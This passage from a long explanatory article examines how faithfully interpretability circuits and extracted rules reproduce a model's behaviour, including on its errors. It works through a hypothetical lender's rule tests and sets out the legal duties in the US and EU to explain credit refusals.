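| Found by hand | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 98.8% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% | 96.5% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% | 98.6% |
| Edge Pruning | about 260 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% | 97.5% |
| Always give the right name | none | 100% | 0% | 99.1% |

The last row, the counterpart of "approve everyone" in the loan example, agrees with the model more often than any of the four circuits. The circuit found by hand has a faithfulness of 0.956, which looks excellent.

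The figures are low because the circuits' outputs differ from the model's. Only two names count as answers, so whenever a circuit fails to reproduce one of the model's errors, it gives the right name. Someone using the circuit to find out why the model made that mistake would be studying a mechanism that doesn't make it. Lal and Mithal's shortened rule lists had a similar weakness on two data sets.

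Other replacement values changed the figures but didn't solve the problem. The best result on errors was 51.4%, for EAP-IG under resampling.

#### Close calls and rare errors

Models often make mistakes when they barely prefer one answer, and a small disturbance can flip such a choice. To see whether this explained the gap in agreement between correct answers and errors, Zhang and colleagues paired 805 of the 884 errors with correctly answered prompts on which the model preferred its answer by nearly the same margin. Under mean ablation, the circuit found by hand agreed with the model on 94.9% of the paired correct answers and 14.8% of the errors, so narrow margins explain very little of its gap. They explain more for the EAP-IG circuit, whose agreement on correct answers fell from 99.1% to 81.9% after the pairing. But it still agreed on only 42.4% of the errors, and some gap remained for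 every circuit and type of ablation on this task.

Close calls mattered more in larger models answering multiple-choice science questions. On the harder questions, one circuit for Llama-3.1 8B that kept 2% of the connections matched 80.0% of the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its errors. It matched only 46.7% of the correct answers paired with errors, so close calls account for the whole gap in that case. In Gemma-2 2B, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained on the easier questions at several circuit sizes.

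Another possible cause is that the examples used to find circuits include few errors. The model answered only 135 of the 13,000 prompts used to find the name circuits incorrectly, although the automated methods selected circuits for matching the model's full output, not just for giving right answers. But errors made up 38% of the examples used to find circuits for Gemma-2 2B on the harder science questions, and a circuit with 1% of the connections still matched 80.3% of the model's correct answers but only 54.4% of its errors.

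Giving errors half of the total weight in ACDC raised agreement on the name task's errors from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%. Because errors are so rare, overall agreement fell. The circuit stopped matching the model on about 31 correct answers for every additional error it matched.

#### Where the gap disappears

The gap disappeared for one circuit on another task, predicting the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The small four-layer model is wrong 35% of the time. An EAP-IG circuit with 500 connections matched 65.6% of the model's correct answers and 69.4% of its errors under mean ablation, and 66.3% of both under resampling. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that a circuit can preserve both kinds of behaviour, but the evidence is weak because the circuit fails to match about a third of the model's correct answers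 and about a third of its errors.

A gap can also shrink because a circuit gets worse. For the documentation circuit found by hand, switching from mean ablation to resampling cut the gap from 41.3 points to 8.2, mainly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%. A report should therefore give both rates, not only the difference.

#### Restoring what the circuit left out

Zhang and colleagues then searched for the parts missing from the name circuit found by hand. They chose 63 of 3,574 possible additions, each a particular head at a particular position in the sentence. They tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model answered wrongly. It agreed with the model on 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, and on 98.9% of the correct answers, down from 99.3%.

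The size of the circuit alone can't explain the improvement, since random additions of the same structure reached between 17% and 41%. A general tendency to choose the repeated name can't explain it either. When the researchers added such a bias to the original circuit, with the same loss in correct answers, it matched only 20.4% of errors. On a further 5,200 prompts, the repair reduced agreement on correct answers by 0.85 points, more than the 0.5-point limit the researchers had set for their search.

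The larger circuit, which had 63 more parts, matched 137 more errors but 106 fewer correct answers, so agreement over all prompts rose only from 98.6% to 98.7%. An analyst who looked only at overall agreement would see almost no reason to add those parts.

The additions also show one reason the model fails. Some of them carry information about the object being given, such as the bone, to the inhibition heads, which can weaken the signal against the repeated name. When the researchers copied only the changed inhibition signal into the original circuit, that circuit gave the same wrong name as the model on 120 of the 137 recovered errors. When they replaced the information from the object with information from the word "snack", the larger circuit switched back to the right name on 107 of the 137.

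So what someone gives can affect whom the model names as the recipient, and the original circuit omits this influence. The influence may also be present on many prompts the model answers correctly, but too weak to change the answer. If so, the original circuit's explanation of those answers is also incomplete, and comparing outputs would never reveal it. Zhang and colleagues therefore call agreement on errors a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit. They traced only this circuit in detail, in a small and old model.

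### Searching for prompts that break a circuit

A circuit can also differ from a model on prompts that the model answers correctly. In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested published circuits adversarially by searching for individual inputs on which a circuit and the full model diverge. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that their tests showed the name circuit can fail systematically on benign inputs. This is the same idea as searching for counterexamples to a rule, and the failures it finds are differences between the circuit's output and the model's.

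In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) applied statistical tests to six published circuits. To pass one of the tests, a circuit had to be about as likely to outperform the model on a random prompt as the model was to outperform the circuit. The two circuits that researchers had built into artificial models passed this test, but all four circuits found in trained models, including the name circuit, failed.

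A search for the worst prompt needs a suitable score. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue that most extremely bad scores on single prompts come from the way faithfulness is calculated. Faithfulness is the circuit's effect divided by the model's effect, where the effect is how much the output changes between a prompt and an altered version of it. If the model's preference for an answer changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the two effects differ by only 0.20, but the faithfulness score is 21.

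In their experiments, the worst ratios tended to occur on prompts where the model's effect was close to zero, while the plain difference tended to be larger where the model's effect was larger. One prompt had a good score with a circuit of 31 connections and a very poor one after the circuit grew. A tester looking for bad prompts should therefore compare answers or plain differences rather than rank the prompts by ratio. This criticism doesn't affect Zhang and colleagues' main result, which is based on answers.

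### Circuits that fail on variants of their own task

Researchers usually average over many examples of a task to find a single circuit for it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether such a circuit also works on other versions of the same task. They made variants by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and found a separate circuit for each one. They then paired the variants and tested each circuit on the other variant in its pair, using 136 pairs from four tasks and three models. Both circuits worked in 43 pairs, only one worked in 86, and neither worked in 7.

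In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one of the boxes. Rai and colleagues found a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B for questions about the first object. Its faithfulness was 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. A test set containing only questions about the first object can't detect this output failure.

Adding the missing variants to the data can create a different problem, a circuit that scores well but combines separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box task in equal numbers and looked for one circuit in Llama-3.1 8B. The separate circuits for the two tasks hardly worked on each other's prompts, with faithfulness of −0.17 and 0.12. The circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as the separate circuits did on their own tasks. But it was largely the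 two mechanisms put together, since 28% of its connections were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither.

Their remedy is to group the examples by which connections matter most for each one before looking for circuits. This largely separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit had worked on the other's variant. In the other pairs, the differences between the resulting circuits were not consistently clearer than those between circuits from random groups.

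However, two circuits that look different may work the same way. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models for a task that requires copying a sequence of tokens, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits contained different connections, but connections found only in the circuits for one set of tokens generally helped on the others too. In all but the smallest model, a core of shared connections recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A tester should therefore run each circuit on the other's prompts, as Rai and colleagues did, instead of only comparing their connections.

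They also found that a circuit's score can depend heavily on how the circuit is run. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a component if the circuit includes any one of them. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A high score obtained this way may come from a much larger circuit than the one in the explanation.

### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

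Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between candidate circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the circuit with the better faithfulness score also performs better. They compared circuits of equal size, scoring each by how close its output probabilities were to the model's. They then measured performance on new prompts, which for most tasks meant how often the circuit gave the model's answer. For four language tasks and four discovery methods, the worse circuit had the better score in 13% to 24% of pairs under resampling. The average difference in performance in those pairs was small, between 0.9 and 2.0 percentage points.

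Zero ablation was much less reliable than resampling. Geng and colleagues altered a published circuit for a task that requires the model to complete a date with a later year, then compared the altered versions with one another. The score ranked the worse circuit higher in 4.4% of pairs under resampling and 53.4% under zero ablation, which is no better than chance. In the zero-ablation mistakes, the higher-ranked circuit performed 25.5 points worse on average.

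Geng and colleagues think that ablation itself causes many of these mistakes. The parts inside a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the model, and ablation replaces those signals with unfamiliar ones. A circuit may then score well because it works with the replacements, not because it contains the mechanism the model normally uses. Impossible loan applicants cause a similar problem.

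To test this, the researchers took 100 pairs that the score had persistently ranked wrongly and restored some of the model's original signals around both circuits. For 96 of the pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used in the search and on new ones. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals they considered was enough. These results support the explanation, though the researchers tried up to 50 restorations per pair and needed only one to work.

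The comparison has a weakness of its own. The measure of which circuit is better also comes from running the circuits under resampling, and it covers only 100 prompts per task. If a model makes mistakes as rarely as GPT-2 small does in Zhang and colleagues' name task, 100 prompts will contain about one error, so a circuit could miss nearly all of the model's errors and still count as the better one. (The two papers share most of their authors.)

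A wrong ranking in this experiment means choosing the circuit with more output failures. It can lead to a failure of reason too, because researchers may then publish the wrong circuit as the mechanism. The study also included artificial models whose mechanism was known in advance. In one of them, zero ablation ranked the worse circuit higher in 72% of comparisons between the known mechanism and an altered version, with an average loss of 61 points.

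### Simplified models outside their training distribution

Some explanations keep all of a model's components but simplify what they compute. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to close brackets in the right order, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the queries and keys in the second attention layer, for example by keeping only the few directions in which these vectors varied most.

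When the simplified model kept only four of the 32 directions, it made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Anyone who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original handled new cases.

Another simplification, giving all of a head's attention to the position with the highest score, had the opposite effect. The simplified model matched the original well on new arrangements of brackets, but it overestimated the original's ability when the brackets were nested more deeply than in training. In those cases, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better.

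These failures appear in the output, but at least some have a cause that was already present in the familiar cases. The simplified queries and keys captured coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer details that the original model used. The coarse information was usually enough for familiar brackets, just as a proxy feature can be enough on ordinary data.

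The researchers found a similar problem in models trained to predict the next character of Java code. After simplification, the models' predictions matched the originals' less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, although agreement did not clearly drop on more deeply nested Java. The gaps were largest in tasks such as repeating a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head that seemed to do this copying reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages. These figures include only characters that the original models predicted correctly, so they don't measure how well the simplified models reproduce the originals' mistakes.

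## Setting pass marks and acting on failures

Whether the lender's test results are good enough depends on what it wants to do with the rules.

A manager who wants a rough summary of how the network treats applicants can use all four rules, because global fidelity is 96.8%, skill is 0.57, and nobody's loan depends on it. The summary only needs a warning that Rule 3 matches the network 60% of the time.

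An engineer looking for faults can work with much worse rules, because each one is only a lead. Rule 3 is worth following up because it fails so often. The network approves 120 people with low incomes and heavy debts, which may be a mistake, or the network may be responding to something that makes them safe. The engineer has to confirm any suspected fault by testing the network itself. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that an unfaithful explanation can hide the source of an error and misdirect the repair.

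A rule used to explain a refusal to a loan applicant needs to meet the highest standard, because the applicant may spend a year paying off a debt or take the lender to court in response to the explanation. The rule has to match the network's decision for that applicant, hold for other applicants who meet its condition, and rest on features that the network uses.

### Legal duties to explain

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice giving the specific, principal reasons. Amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act created this duty in 1976, and federal rules called Regulation B set out the details. Shanklin and colleagues quote the official commentary, under which the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must include every factor that was a principal reason, but need not explain how or why a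 factor counted against the applicant.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency in charge, said in 2022 that this duty applies in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the act and the commentary did not change. An April 2026 rule removed a test for discriminatory effects from Regulation B but left the notice requirement in place.

A US notice can list "missed payments" without a threshold, so a slightly wrong threshold would not make the notice false. The intervention result for Rule 2 is more serious because the network would still have refused most of the applicants tested if they had missed no payments. A notice that gives only missed payments may therefore be inaccurate or may omit a principal reason, such as days overdrawn.

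European law is more specific about what the explanation must contain. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The credit agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court, the agency's information suggested that she was creditworthy, which contradicted the assessment.

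The Court held that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in decisions based solely on automated processing. If the agency's actual assessment differed from the one it described, it must explain how it reached the actual result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because people could not easily understand them.

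The judgment also allows a national court to accept information about how far different personal data would have changed the result. A flip test on the network provides this information, so a letter to the applicant who earns 39,000 could give the network's threshold of 46,000 instead of the rules' 40,000.

A company that considers its method a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. This gives someone outside the company the kind of access that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg thought an auditor needs.

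Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers listed high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring, and can apply even when a person makes the final decision.

The status of this right in late 2026 is unclear. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, but postponed the main rules for the high-risk systems on this list, including the rules that classify them as high-risk, until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not named in the postponement, but it depends on that classification. Systems already in use by the new date come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, with a separate deadline for public authorities.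 A private lender may therefore be able to argue that it does not yet have to give anyone an Article 86 explanation.

None of these laws sets a minimum precision or prescribes a test. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks for EU guidelines to ensure that explanations are meaningful and that people can act on them.

### Tests that rank explanations differently

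The lender has to choose its tests carefully, because respectable tests can put the same two explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues prove this for three common ones. One applies to explanations that give each feature a number, and checks whether the numbers predict how the output changes when the features change. The other two can be applied to a plain list of features. Write s(x) for how strongly the model supports its decision on input x. Then

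removal score = s(x) − s(x without the listed features)

retention loss = s(x) − s(x with only the listed features)

A good explanation has a high removal score and a low retention loss. (Researchers usually call these comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but this is not the same as the sufficiency of a rule.)

Suppose a network starts with a 10% probability of refusal. It adds 65 percentage points if the applicant has missed payments, has been overdrawn for many days, or both, and 20 points if the applicant has been in their current job for less than a year. An applicant with all three problems has a 95% probability of refusal.

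| Reason given | Probability without it | Removal score | Probability with only this problem | Retention loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 95% | 0 | 75% | 20 |
| Short time in job | 75% | 20 | 30% | 65 |

The removal score ranks the job above the missed payments, because the days overdrawn keep the probability high even without the missed payments. The retention loss ranks them the other way round, because the missed payments alone come much closer to producing the result than the job alone does. The removal score would matter more to an applicant who can fix only one problem, and the retention loss to an auditor who wants to know what is enough for a refusal.

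Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in credit notices. It compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their scores among the factors. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons.

In one example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the score for default risk by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check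 it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this example, but if two problems were present and either alone was enough for a penalty, it would assign no effect to either.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the explanation has to guide the choice. A refused applicant wants to know where the application fell short, so the researchers favour a reference applicant who only just qualified, whereas the bank's illustration used one at the 75th percentile on every factor. They find that the purpose gives no equally clear answer on how to treat factors that act together.

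### Fixing the marks before testing

Before testing, the lender should write down the pass marks and three choices about the test: which altered inputs it will use, what response from the network will count in a rule's favour, and how it will combine the results. The eight tests Shanklin and colleagues analysed differ in these three choices.

Rule 2's precision is estimated at exactly 95.0%, with an interval from 92.4% to 96.7%. With a pass mark of 95%, the rule passes if the lender uses the estimate and fails if it uses the bottom of the interval. A lender that has already seen these figures can choose whichever comparison gives the result it wants.

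Trying many tests creates a similar problem. If a bad rule has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck, it has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. Real tests overlap, so the chance is probably lower, but Dembinsky and colleagues found 41 groups of measures, which gives a lender many to try. They also warn that people who judge explanations from a few examples may pick the favourable ones.

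Suppose the lender sets these marks for reasons given to applicants:

- The bottom of the 95% interval for precision is at least 95%.
- The rules' flip point is within 1,000 of the network's in at least 90% of 300 sampled cases.
- The network responds to interventions as the rules predict in at least 90% of cases.

The numbers are invented like the rest of the example, and a lender could reasonably choose stricter ones.

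### A one-page report

*Context-Adaptive Inference* offers a short checklist for reporting explanations. It includes the data used, the type of surrogate and its settings, the measures of faithfulness, how much the results vary between runs, any limits on computing, and known failures. For a small rule set, most of this fits at the top of one page:

- **Versions:** the network, the rule set and the date of each
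- **Use:** reasons for individual applicants
- **Population:** 10,000 ordinary applications that played no part in the extraction
- **Marks:** the three above, with the date on which the lender set them

The results follow. Each applicant counts under the first rule that applies, and all the counterexamples in the table are real applications.

| | Rule 1 (approve) | Rule 2 (refuse) | Rule 3 (refuse) | Default (approve) |
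|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 70% | 4% | 3% | 23% |
| Precision | 99.5% | 95.0% | 60.0% | 93.7% |
| 95% interval | 99.3% to 99.6% | 92.4% to 96.7% | 54.4% to 65.4% | 92.6% to 94.6% |
| Counterexamples | 35 | 20 | 120 | 145 |
| Flip test | One case: income threshold 6,000 too low | No flip at zero missed payments in 228 of 285 cases | One case: income threshold 6,000 too low | No condition to test |
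| Intervention | Not yet done | 20% (16% to 25%) | Not needed after the precision result | No condition to test |
| Verdict | On hold | Do not give as a reason | Do not give as a reason | Gives no reason |

The lender may show Rule 1 to applicants if it passes the remaining tests. One bad flip point does not determine whether the rule passes, because the pass mark applies to 300 cases. The error also affects few people, since the network refuses only 35 of the 7,000 applicants the rule covers. The most useful intervention is to change details that Rule 1 leaves out, such as debts and days overdrawn, because the rule implies that they make no difference. Lowering income below 40,000 is less informative, since the default rule would still approve many of these applicants.

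Rule 2 falls just short of the pass mark for precision and fails the intervention test badly. Rule 3's low precision is enough to fail it, so the tester can skip the remaining queries. A letter based on the default rule could say only that no other rule applied.

The one rule that might pass explains approvals, and few people ask why they got a loan. The network refuses 740 of the 10,000 applicants, and the lender cannot give any of them an acceptable reason.

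### Repairing or withholding a rule

The analyst can try to split Rule 3. If, for example, the 120 people the network approves have more savings than the 180 it refuses, one rule could cover applicants with savings and another those without. For Rule 2, the obvious change is to add a condition or a separate rule for days overdrawn.

More rules make the list harder to read and need more data. If each new version of Rule 3 covered 150 people, agreement on all 150 would show only that the version's true disagreement rate is probably below 2%. The analyst also needs fresh applications for this test, because the split was based on the old ones. A solver can add conditions until no counterexamples remain, but the rules may become long. Balanced training could make Rule 3 worse, since its mistakes are all approvals.

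Withholding a bad rule is quicker, but the lender then has to report how many people get no explanation. In *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches*, Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues extracted rules from networks that classify images, and counted any image that no rule covered as an agreement between the rules and the network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fidelity was 76.6%, and no rule applied to 24.4% of the test images. Without those automatic agreements, the rules matched the network on about 69% of the images they covered. The 22,233 rules covered an average of about six training images each.

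A lender can omit a weak rule from a general summary, but where the law requires a reason for refusing an applicant, the lender must still give one. It could pass these applications to a loan officer and put the officer's own reasons in the letter. This takes staff time and works only if the officer actually makes the decision. Otherwise the lender needs another way to explain the network's decision.

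### Building a rule for one case

Boutay and colleagues suggest building a separate rule for a case when no existing rule applies or the rules that apply disagree. *Fidex and FidexGlo* (2025) describes how to do this. The method for one case, Fidex, works as follows:

1. It starts with a rule that has no conditions and gives the network's output for the case.
2. It tries the possible thresholds on every feature and adds the comparison that most improves the rule's agreement with the network on the training examples.
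3. It repeats this until the rule reaches the required fidelity, which is 100% by default, or until it has taken the maximum number of steps, ten by default.

By default, the final rule Fidex produces must cover at least two examples. Computing time grows with the number of steps, features, thresholds per feature and training examples. With 30 features, 50 thresholds each, 10,000 examples and ten steps, Fidex makes about 150 million comparisons, which takes a computer little time. A 64-by-64-pixel image can have over a million thresholds, so for images Fidex skips many of them at random.

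Fidex also has to locate exactly where the network's output can change, which it does using a special first layer that rounds each feature to one of a fixed number of values. A lender with an ordinary network would have to add such a layer and retrain the network, so Fidex would explain the new network and not the one that made the earlier decisions.

A fidelity threshold of 100% is a weak test if the rule covers only two examples. Even if those two were a fresh random sample and the rule matched the network on both, the true disagreement rate could be as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. The evidence is weaker still because Fidex chose the rule for fitting those examples. The lender should raise the minimum coverage to a few hundred examples, or test each rule on new cases, and accept that Fidex will sometimes find no suitable rule.

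FidexGlo, the global version, builds a rule for every training example, then selects the rules that cover the most examples until every example is covered. On new cases, its rule sets agreed with the models more than 99% of the time on breast cancer data and about 93% of the time on photographs of faces. These figures measure only whether the outputs match, and a rule for one case can still use a proxy feature, so it needs an intervention test too.

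### Replacing the network

Rudin would avoid these repairs by starting with a model that people can read. The rule in the letter would then be the rule used to make the decision. Rudin adds that the owner of a network with an explanation has two models to troubleshoot instead of one, and that complicated models make mistakes more likely in everyday use. COMPAS, for example, needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks get 1% of the entries wrong, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error.

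Rudin disputes the usual objection that readable models predict less well, and calls a necessary trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, especially for structured data (tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or income). Rudin argues that when such data is carefully prepared, logistic regression and rule lists often do about as well as neural networks and boosted trees.

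A list of three rules predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three. Many people would object to the list's use of sex, but they can see that it uses it.

Rudin also describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped the team correct problems in the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

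Other evidence in the rule-extraction literature is mixed and mostly indirect. Alsowail and colleagues' breast cancer rules were slightly less accurate than their network, while Kodavanti and colleagues' rules were more accurate than their network on unusual patients. Both sets of rules came from networks, so the results show that short rules can predict well, but not that an analyst could have found them without a network.

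Craven and Shavlik's heart disease results are evidence against Rudin's view, because trees learned directly from the patient data were much less accurate than the network. But the experiment is about thirty years old and used data from only 303 patients, and Rudin objects to comparisons between old tree algorithms and much newer networks.

The loss of accuracy can be much larger for images. The rules of Boutay and colleagues were right on 72.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 92.7% for the network, although the gap was less than one percentage point on handwritten digits. Rudin's claim is about structured data, so these results don't test it directly. For images, Rudin recommends building readable parts into the network.

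Comparisons on fixed data also miss the benefit Rudin saw in the grid project, where people used a readable model to improve the data. The claim that readable models need not be less accurate on structured data is plausible for a loan model with a few dozen features, but a lender should test the claim on its own records. It could train several readable models on past loans and compare them with the network on loans that none of them has seen.

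One candidate is the extracted rule set itself. If the lender decided by the four rules, each rule, including Rule 3, would be a true reason. The switch would change 320 decisions in every 10,000, giving loans to 180 people whom the network refuses and refusing 140 whom it approves. The lender can use repayment records to check whether the 140 repaid their loans, but it has no such records for the 180, so it would have to try the rules on a small scale to learn the full cost.

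### When to test again

A new network needs the full set of tests, even if the lender trained it on the same data and it is as accurate as the old one, because it may rely on different features. Under the AI Act, significantly changing an older system's design after December 2027 could also make it subject to the rules for high-risk systems.

If the network stays the same but the applicants change, the lender should first measure coverage and precision again, then repeat the flip and intervention tests on any kind of applicant that was rare in the old sample.

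A change to one rule can affect the others because the rules have a fixed order. If the lender deleted Rule 2, 100 of that rule's 400 applicants would move to Rule 3 and the other 300 to the default rule. The network refuses 285 of those 300, so the default rule's precision would fall from 93.7% to 83.5%.

Between full tests, the lender can record whether the rules and the network agree on each new application. In a month with 700 applicants under Rule 1, it should expect three or four disagreements. Ten or more would occur by chance in fewer than one month in 200, so that many would be a good reason to test again. If the network began using different features but its outputs still matched the rules, this record would not show the change, so the lender should also repeat a small intervention test at regular intervals.
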